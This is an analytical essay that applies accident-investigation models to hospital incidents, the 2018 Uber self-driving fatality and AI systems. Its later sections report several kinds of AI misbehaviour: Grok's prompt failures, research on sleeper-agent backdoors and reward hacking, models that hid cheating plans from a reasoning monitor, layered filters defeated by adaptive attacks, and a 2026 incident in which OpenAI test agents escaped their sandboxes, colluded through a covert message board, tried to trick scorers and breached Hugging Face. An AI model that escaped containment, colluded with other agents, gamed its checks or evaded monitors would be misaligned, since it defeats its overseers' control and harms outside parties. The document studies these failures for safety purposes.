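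Chance explains only a little of this. The American claims averaged 0.074 per doctor across some 900,000 doctors. If they had fallen at random, doctors with at least two claims would have accounted for 1 − e^(−0.074), or about 7 per cent, of all claims, instead of 32 per cent. Speciality explains some of the rest, because neurosurgeons were about four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another claim after the first. Complaints and claims are also imperfect measures of harm, since a rude doctor may attract more of them than a dangerous one. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that individuals are interchangeable.

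The claims data do not support a return to blame as the main remedy, however. The 66,426 claims involved 54,099 doctors, so only 12,327 claims (19 per cent) were a doctor's second or later in the period. Removing every doctor after one paid claim would have prevented at most those later claims and ended more than 50,000 careers. A regulator would do better to look for doctors with several complaints and find out what is wrong. In STAMP's terms, licensing bodies and hospitals have to keep unsafe practitioners away from patients, and complaints are part of their feedback, so a hospital's failure to act on a surgeon's record is a systemic problem even when the surgeon is also unsafe.

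### Does punishment stop people reporting?

Fear of punishment could do the most damage to the reporting of near misses. According to the National Patient Safety Foundation, near misses happen 10 to 300 times as often as the harm they could have led to, so a hospital that hears about them can act before anyone is hurt. But they are the easiest events to hide, because often only the person who made the mistake knows about it. The foundation warns that staff who merely believe a review led to punishment may never trust later reviews. It gives no figures for how many reports would be lost as a result.

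In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers who filed them from punishment, except for sabotage or negligence due to drink or drugs. According to Naviair, the Danish air traffic control service, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Schiphol airport. Bert Ruitenberg, who represented controllers internationally, said reports then fell by about half.

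Both are before-and-after comparisons made by people who favoured protection. Denmark also introduced a new reporting system and made reporting compulsory, which would have increased the number of reports even without protection. The country kept penalties for the worst conduct, so its case doesn't show that every sanction does harm.

Hospital staff give reasons besides fear of punishment for not reporting incidents. Sue Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia about barriers to reporting. The barrier they agreed with most often was never getting feedback, at 58 per cent of doctors and 62 per cent of nurses. The claim that punishment reduces reporting is plausible and has some support, but a hospital that stops punishing people will probably still get few reports if it ignores the ones it receives.

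### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone was distracting her.

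The driver's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the trip looking down, once for more than 26 seconds, and looked up about a second before the impact. The agency calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking or steering in time.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. At each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators met them routinely. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not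 to brake hard at all if that would only make the crash less severe without preventing it.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system prevented a collision in 17, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

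In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, who then did both jobs. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Nobody had reported or disciplined Vasquez before the crash in March 2018.

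The NTSB named as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor oversight and its failure to deal with automation complacency (people's tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails). Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, thought Uber's managers had been complacent too, because they removed the second person while the tests were going well. The agency also named Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision, possibly affected by drugs, to cross where she did. A decorative brick path on the central reservation had looked like a place to walk, and the city later replaced it with rocks.

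Reason's tests give no simple answer about Vasquez. She knew the rule, and a ban on streaming television at the wheel is workable, so she appears to have been reckless. However, the NTSB describes her distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of automation complacency. The 18 operators show that she was not alone, but Uber kept no record of how many recordings it had checked, so nobody can say what share of her colleagues used their phones. Uber also asked operators to report their own violations but made phone use a dismissible offence, which gave them a strong reason not to report it.

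The facts were in dispute too. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her conduct was closer to a routine shortcut. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided between the two accounts.

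### Who answered for it

Prosecutors considered the company first. Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) explains that another county took the case to avoid a conflict of interest, because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. In March 2019 that other county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to the letter quoted in WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). The NTSB did not publish its findings about Uber's safety culture until eight months later.

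Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told him that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that somebody was bound to be hit eventually.

| | Part in the death, according to the NTSB | Consequences | Means of preventing another |
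|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause | Criminal conviction, probation | Her own attention, on her own shifts |
| Uber | Contributing factor | No charge; a settlement with the family; a ban on testing in Arizona | Software, staffing and supervision of every test car |
| Arizona | Contributing factor | None | Power to require a safety plan before allowing tests |

The NTSB states that it does not assign blame, but its reports label one finding the probable cause and list the others below it. NHPR reported that the agency had found Vasquez's inattention to be the "main cause". Readers could reasonably take that as a verdict on who was most to blame.

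When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's braking system on and fitted a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed the software to account for people crossing the road anywhere and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber made these changes more than four years before Vasquez's conviction. Losing permission to test in Arizona may have helped push the company to act, but its workers also bore the consequences. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that about 300 backup drivers and other staff lost their jobs when Uber withdrew from the state.

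### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been what Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's behaviour can fall on a person who had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its maker, while the nearest human takes the blame.

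The idea fits the prosecutions well, since the only person convicted of a crime was Vasquez, who was sitting in the car. It fits the crash less well because she had enough control to prevent the death. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to respond instantly, but Vasquez would have had a few seconds if she had been watching.

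Uber's more unreasonable demand was that the operator keep watching for hours while the car drove itself, on a route she had already completed 73 times. The NTSB found that research consistently shows people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had removed most of the other defences and relied on operators to keep watching, but it did almost nothing to check that they were.

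Vasquez can deserve a sanction for watching television, if that is what she did, and Uber can also deserve one for how it ran the tests, because blaming one does not excuse the other. Elish warns that a conviction can satisfy the demand for justice and end the inquiry. An employer that assigns someone to watch an automated system or check an AI model's output should be able to show beforehand that the person has the time, information and authority to step in, and that an ordinary person could sustain the attention the job requires.

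## Applying accident models to systems built on trained AI models

Many people now have the job Uber gave Vasquez, watching an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Accident models come from plants, aircraft and hospitals, where engineers wrote any control program and could read it afterwards. Developers train a large AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its output scores well on examples, then steer it with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. After an incident, they can change the prompt, train the model further, or change the people and equipment around it.

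### Grok's instructions

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to correct its chatbot Grok three times after a change to its instructions. Grok replies publicly to users of the social network X. In February, users noticed that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company reversed the change. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune, 2025). According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, so xAI already had some kind of check.

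On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball salaries or a wrestling match. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that somebody had changed the prompt without permission and bypassed the review. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that no employee could change one without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

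Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to another part of the code restored some old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff experimented with the instructions and traced the problem to a few lines, including one telling Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and another telling it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. As a result, Grok joined in when a thread contained hate speech. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

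In February, xAI fixed only the last error in the chain. It removed one line and blamed a new employee, but kept a review process that could miss such a line. Its May measures went further, but the review it promised covered employees' edits to the prompt, and in July the instructions came in through code elsewhere. By xAI's account, another incident followed each of the first two remedies.

The three cases can be described as the same accident. The offending replies had little in common, but each time new instructions went live, apparently before anyone had found out how Grok would behave under them. A safety constraint could require xAI to test the whole system with any change that alters Grok's instructions before the change goes live, whatever route it takes.

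The old instructions were live for 16 hours, until about three the next afternoon, although xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning. Perhaps the round-the-clock monitoring team did not exist yet, missed the replies overnight, or had no authority to switch Grok off. Each possibility would need a different remedy. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked which checks the company had introduced after May, and whether testing before the July update had given any warning. Jewish Insider reports that xAI called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" in its reply to lawmakers.

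Nobody outside xAI has confirmed its explanations. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model. But an instruction to match a user's tone leads a model to praise Hitler only if its training allows it. Running the same instructions on several other models would show how much of the fault lay in the training. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, records another investigation in March 2026 into racist posts that users had prompted. If the summary is accurate, similar harm may have recurred without a faulty update.

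### Retraining every copy

Training hospital staff is a weak action, but the reasons for that do not apply to an AI model. A company can replace every copy it runs with the retrained model, and the effect of retraining does not fade between updates. In the invented hospital with one expected harm a year, a course that permanently halved slips for all ten nurses would have kept the figure at 0.5. Retraining a model looks strong by the standard of the action hierarchy because it does not rely on anyone's memory.

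That standard does not cover whether the training taught the right lesson. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on by making the automatic checks pass without solving the problem. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, including attempts at sabotage. After standard safety training based on chat-like conversations, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with software tools. Anyone who had tested the remedy only in chat would have concluded that it worked. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating in the first place.

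A fault can also survive training that targets it directly. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the fault. In a related experiment, they trained a model on inputs that provoked its hidden behaviour, and it became better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar text, so the fault remained but was harder to find. The researchers planted these faults, so the experiments show that such faults can persist, but not how often they arise by accident.

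Penalising a model can damage the feedback its developers rely on, much as punishing staff can reduce reporting. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to read another's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat. When they penalised such plans heavily during training, the monitored model stopped writing them down but went on cheating.

Retraining therefore reaches every copy of a model, but what the model learns from it is uncertain. A company should test the retrained model in situations missing from the new training examples, and repeat the tests on each later model, because further training may undo the correction. Retraining can also put a new fault into every copy at once, whereas a hospital that teaches one ward a bad procedure harms only that ward's patients.

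### A person who approves the output

Many companies have a person approve a model's proposals before they are carried out. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this person can become another moral crumple zone, like a nurse who is blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's harmful recommendation.

Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such a job is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be the most difficult. The operator also gets less practice. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. And if a company uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people do, a person can hardly check those decisions as they happen.

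Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, applies a similar argument to agents that repair faults in online services. The usual proposal is that an agent tries first and calls an engineer when it gets stuck. Hochstein expects that one day the agents will fail at several repairs before anyone calls for help. The engineer will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did while trying to fix it, possibly while they are still trying. This is a forecast, but it follows from giving people only the cases that the automation could not handle.

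Ben Green (2022) found the same weakness in government. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the intended oversight. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can point to the person checking it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

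In a 2026 post, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Another post, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had probably switched from checking every step to watching the work as a whole.

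A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests may be harmless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the approval rates of a user who stops only the dangerous requests and a user who approves everything will differ by just 0.1 percentage points. An employer needs to know what share of dangerous requests people stop, and could measure it by occasionally inserting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as airports do when they add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images that screeners check.

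It also helps to ask people less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that limiting which files and network addresses the agent could reach had cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. With fewer requests to review, the approver can spend more time on each. The limits also work whether or not anyone is paying attention, as long as somebody has set them up correctly and the agent can't get round them.

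### Safeguards that fail together

Developers commonly add several safeguards to a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and using other models to screen its inputs and outputs. These safeguards multiply protection only to the extent that they fail independently. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai (2025) applied this point to research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, they compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, to see how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap. Their analysis is conceptual, so it can identify shared weaknesses but can't measure how often the techniques would fail together.

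Measurements of ordinary mistakes suggest that different models fail less independently than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Quiz errors are only indirect evidence about failures to spot a dangerous request, but a manager who buys a second company's model to check the first should not count it as an independent barrier.

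The Swiss cheese model has a further limitation here because it treats hazards as random, whereas an attacker can search for holes. If four independent barriers each fail one time in ten, a random hazard gets past all four only once in 10,000 attempts. An attacker who can tell which barrier stopped him, and can reuse whatever got him past the earlier ones, needs about ten attempts per barrier, or 40 in all.

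*STACK* (2025), by Ian McKenzie and colleagues, tested a model with one filter on its input and another on its output. None of the dangerous requests got through when the researchers used existing attacks. They then found a way past each layer separately and combined these methods, and 71 per cent got through. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attackers who could adapt to the defence beat most of the twelve more than 90 per cent of the time.

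People designed those attacks, but an agent pursuing a goal can also search for ways past a safeguard. Hochstein wrote after OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security, in the incident that also affected the company Hugging Face. Hospital staff get around barriers too, but an agent can make many more attempts and may try things that would not occur to a colleague. A safeguard's record against accidental errors is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform against a capable agent. Testers need to try to defeat the safeguard, and to keep trying after it first stops them.

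### What STPA studies add

STPA does not assume that something must break for an accident to happen, so it should suit systems built on trained AI models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a hypothetical AI company and compared the result with an existing outline of the argument that the company's system was safe. Frontier AI companies' published safety policies describe workshops and discussions with experts, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

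Mylius found technical faults, and also organisational and human causes that the outline had not made explicit. For example, security staff might know that work should stop but lack the authority to stop it when research managers wanted it finished. A command might also fail unnoticed because nothing reported whether it had worked. The procedure reveals such causes because the analyst must ask, for every command, who might fail to give it in time and why. An analyst who starts from the model's capabilities may never ask who can overrule the security team.

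The comparison favoured STPA because the outline was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, and one of the two people who reported it, John Thomas, helped develop STPA. Mylius suggests that AI models could save time by doing part of the analysis, but a model might overlook the same hazards in the analysis as in its ordinary work.

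*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts a list of AI-specific factors to consider. It starts with the simplest control loop, in which people operate a system that contains a model, and examines how the model could cause the operators to lose control at each part of the loop.

| Part of the loop | One way to lose control |
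|---|---|
| The operators' rule for acting | They know they should switch the model off, but the business depends on it |
| The operators' beliefs about the model | They trust its test results, but it can recognise a test and behaves differently afterwards |
| The model and the system around it | It obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals |
| The channel for commands | It rejects a genuine command by treating the sender as an impostor |

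Some of the other entries would be familiar to Rasmussen, such as the one in which governments or companies may relax their rules after a quiet period that was only luck. In a stranger entry, the model understands the designers' intentions better than the operator does and, unlike a reactor's valve, refuses a command because obeying it would be dangerous. An analyst would have to decide whether the safety constraint is that the model obeys or that it avoids the hazard.

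Barrett and colleagues' list does not cover several agents acting together, models that modify themselves, systems with no single controller, joint decisions by people and AI, malicious people, or any stage before the system goes into use. Managers and regulators appear only as the source of the operators' constraints, although many of the most useful findings about Walkerton concerned the levels above the operators. The only full example is an invented intelligence agency that uses agents to look for bomb threats in chats, and Barrett and colleagues did the analysis themselves.

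A harder problem is enforcing the constraints that STAMP depends on. At the English chemical reactor, a programmer could write the rule about catalyst and water into the computer once somebody had stated it. An AI developer can state a rule just as clearly, but can only train the model to follow it and test whether it does. Kroll and colleagues raise this as an open question about using STAMP for AI. In the meantime, an analyst can constrain the parts of the system where exact rules can be enforced, such as what the model can connect to and who must approve a new version before it goes live.

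### Whether the model itself is a hazard

Kroll and colleagues make the broadest case for applying accident research to AI. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations, incentives and technology, and that testing a model alone cannot establish it. Their title refers to AUC, a common measure of how well a model sorts cases. They consider a system that does harm unsafe whatever its AUC.

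One of their examples is a model that American health care providers used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their past care. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the fault, as at the reactor, lay in the task people had given the computer.

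They also ask what use a safety test is if managers release a product that has failed it. Their preferred precedent comes from engineers who keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and the company delays new features when a service exceeds that limit. Managers can still overrule the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review. This arrangement would help the security staff in Mylius's analysis, because they would not have to win the argument during the emergency.

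Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think such questions draw attention away from how harm arises in real systems. Researchers who worry about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, have a strong reply. A company controls a model through what it learns about the model's behaviour. If the model behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere, the company gets wrong feedback, and so will independent reviewers and braver managers. Better management might lead a company to test more widely or to wait, but it can't make training produce the intended goals.

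Barrett and colleagues' list treats some cases of misalignment as flaws in the operators' process model, because the operators believe the AI model has one goal when it has another. Correcting that belief would be valuable, but it would not change the AI model's goal. Barrett and colleagues say explicitly that their framework does not try to solve alignment.

Kroll and colleagues could correctly answer that a misaligned model does harm only if an organisation trains it and gives it access to something that matters, which makes organisational reform essential. The same is true of the toxic liquid at Bhopal, but safety there also depended on knowing how the liquid reacts with water. Kroll and colleagues themselves rank removing a hazard above controlling it. Removing the hazard of a misaligned model means either finding a way to train the right goals, which is the technical work they think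 receives too much attention, or not using the model.

The second option is also available to anyone who draws a control structure and finds that it would not keep the system under control. Barrett and colleagues admit that a sufficiently advanced AI may be impossible to control, and suggest that an analysis could still be useful if it persuaded the designers not to build it. For that to happen, someone would need the authority to cancel the project, and those involved would have to agree beforehand which findings would be enough to cancel it.

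## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, explained in two ways

OpenAI's staff twice had reason to stop a test of its AI models in the summer of 2026. They let it run the first time, and the second time they restarted it within two days. By the end of that week, the models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the known facts come from OpenAI's own account of the accident, a technical report published in August 2026.

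### From May to July

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have had no access to the internet. OpenAI left off safeguards that it applies to its public products so that it could measure the most a model could do. Many copies of a model worked as agents, each on its own task, and could download software packages from a service that OpenAI hosted. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

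The behaviour began in training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach, and it looked for another way to get them. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the package service asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, so the service became a message board for agents that should have been working separately. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board, and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

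On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and took it down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Over 5 and 6 July, the responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with the known routes closed, and told its developer about a flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July.

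By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. From 11 to 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was the source of the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had also been attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which played no part in the break-in, and on 19 July those attacks set off an alert. Staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in, and linked the agents to it. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

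### The last event and its remedies

An investigator who stopped at the last event would report that an experimental model, while attempting a hacking exercise, used unknown software flaws to leave its sandbox and attack another company. If he wanted to blame a person, he would name whoever advised against stopping the run on 27 June. He would recommend withdrawing the model, fixing the flaws, and retraining or dismissing the adviser.

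By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had also got into Hugging Face, and on 19 July a third model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of the package service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed hacking by their own models during tests. Withdrawing one model therefore leaves much of the risk in place, just as replacing one nurse would in the invented hospital.

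OpenAI had already tried repairing flaws. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt package service came online.

The advice of 27 June is harder to judge. In a hacking test, signs of hacking may only mean that the test is working. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports an allegation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI took the alert that way, so a colleague might well have given the same advice. But the responders had found the message board, which was not part of the test. OpenAI has not published the rules they worked under or what else they knew, so outsiders can't apply Reason's substitution test properly. Stopping the run that day might not have prevented the break-in. When staff interrupted the tests a week later, they closed the routes they knew about and restarted.

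### The same events in CAST

An analyst using CAST could start with three safety constraints. Agents under test must not reach systems outside the test. Agents with separate tasks must not exchange information or tools. If agents do either, OpenAI must stop the run and keep it stopped until it understands how they did it.

Agents that misused the package service could both contact each other and reach the internet. This was a common-cause failure, because a single service undermined the sandbox in two ways. Contact between agents also made each one more dangerous, since one agent's discovery became available to all the others.

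| Controllers | Responsibility | What they knew or believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers of the training and tests | Contain the agents and reward only the intended behaviour | They had tested the sandbox and thought it secure | Ran the tests without production safeguards |
| The team that noticed the board in late May | Warn people who could act | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Not published |
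| On-call staff on 27 June | Stop a run that had left its limits | The activity came from a hacking test | Advised that stopping was unnecessary |
| Leaders of the July response | Restart only when it was safe | Agents had taken over one service | Closed the known routes and restarted |

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so their process model had an important flaw. They thought they were dealing with an intrusion into one service, for which closing the way in is a sensible remedy, and did not know that agents had been pooling discoveries for weeks. The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect.

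*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, identifies the missed information as the observation made in late May. The technical report shows that the responders on 27 June had also found the board. So the leaders lacked something that people doing the same kind of work had learned eight days earlier. OpenAI has not explained why. Perhaps nobody reported it, a report reached someone who did not see its importance, or nobody was responsible for it. Each possibility needs a different remedy. OpenAI does say that such behaviour does not fit neatly into either its safety or its security categories, which recalls Leplat's finding that accidents cluster where groups' responsibilities meet.

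### Conditions further back

Decisions about training and testing had made it more likely that agents would look for a way out. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board in July. Each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as each of the other 700, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47. Time may account for part of this, because OpenAI allowed some agents to reason for far longer than its customers can, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to find the board.

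The research model's training had emphasised persistence and collaboration with other agents. It had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI searched its old records and found that this kind of cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

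OpenAI later found that restoring ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 700 agents joined the attack. If the reduction had applied equally to all of them, about seven would still have joined, or perhaps fewer because agents encouraged one another, and even one could have found a way in.

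OpenAI had a reason to leave off safeguards that would have hidden what the models could do. It had less reason to leave off the monitors, AI models that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, because monitoring would not have changed the test result. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved them using what it learned from the incident, so we can't infer much from this about how well they would catch an unfamiliar problem.

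OpenAI's report contains almost nothing about budgets, deadlines or executives' decisions. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a Reuters report based on five unnamed people, who said that security concerns had reached executives and the board, and that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security review of each change. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks the security of its internal tools. Nobody has shown that one of those changes led to the July break-in, so they are only a possible latent condition.

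### Where the systemic account struggles

In July, the responders removed a shared credential, closed routes and restricted what agents could request. None of these measures depends on anybody's attention, as a reminder would, so it is hard to blame the recurrence on weak remedies. The repairs failed because they covered only the routes that responders knew about, like blocking one of the five wrong ports in the hospital example. Unlike the nurses in that example, the agents were searching for another way through.

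Nobody at OpenAI knew of the remaining flaws, so the responders could not have listed them, but they could have asked whether agents needed that service at all. OpenAI removed the service from the research environment after 20 July, which protects against both known and unknown flaws in it. Removing it on 6 July is easy to recommend in hindsight, but doing so would presumably have delayed a lot of research, and the leaders thought they had found the problem. They would have had a much better reason to accept the delay if they had known about the board.

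But better communication would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes their behaviour as misaligned, and some of them recognised that they were exceeding their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and continued. Another held back until a different agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. Others refused to take part.

Many agents also misunderstood how the test was scored. Most already had an answer to submit, according to OpenAI, but they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes days of effort to trick the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents had nothing to gain from attacking Hugging Face. Impossible tasks help explain why agents joined the board, but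 this false belief better explains why many went on to the attack.

A STAMP analysis can include an agent's mistaken beliefs about the scorer or about who could give permission. It does not explain why an agent went past a limit it recognised; that requires studying the model and its training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. But the misalignment has organisational causes too, because OpenAI set up the training that rewarded cheating.

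OpenAI is less convincing when it attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. None of the three was rare at OpenAI. More than a fifth of the test consisted of tasks no model had solved, OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Hopkins similarly thought that people too readily put major accidents down to coincidence.

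TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. The company still considered Hugging Face the most severe case it had found, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). It was evidently not rare for agents to exceed their limits, though damage on that scale may well have been.

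### Weak and strong actions in OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's August 2026 plan covers security, monitoring, training and incident response. Its main measures differ in how much they depend on people's attention.

| Measure | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a controlled cache of web content | Strong | It works whether or not anyone is watching |
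| Put separate network controls on each sandbox and on the wider system | Strong, if they are independent | One fault should not open both |
| Use AI agents to attack the defences regularly | Intermediate | It finds flaws that somebody then has to fix |
| Monitor agents' reasoning and page staff about serious alerts | Intermediate | Detection is automatic, but staff still have to judge the alert |
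| Clarify when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run | Weak | People have to know the rules and follow them under pressure |
| Train models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust other agents' instructions | Uncertain | It reaches every copy, but may not teach the intended lesson |

The plan contains a larger share of strong actions than hospital plans usually do, although several were unfinished when OpenAI published it. It makes an exception for cached web content, even though agents in a separate experiment in May had used that cache to reach outside systems. Like the package service, the cache is a shared tool that OpenAI keeps because some work needs it.

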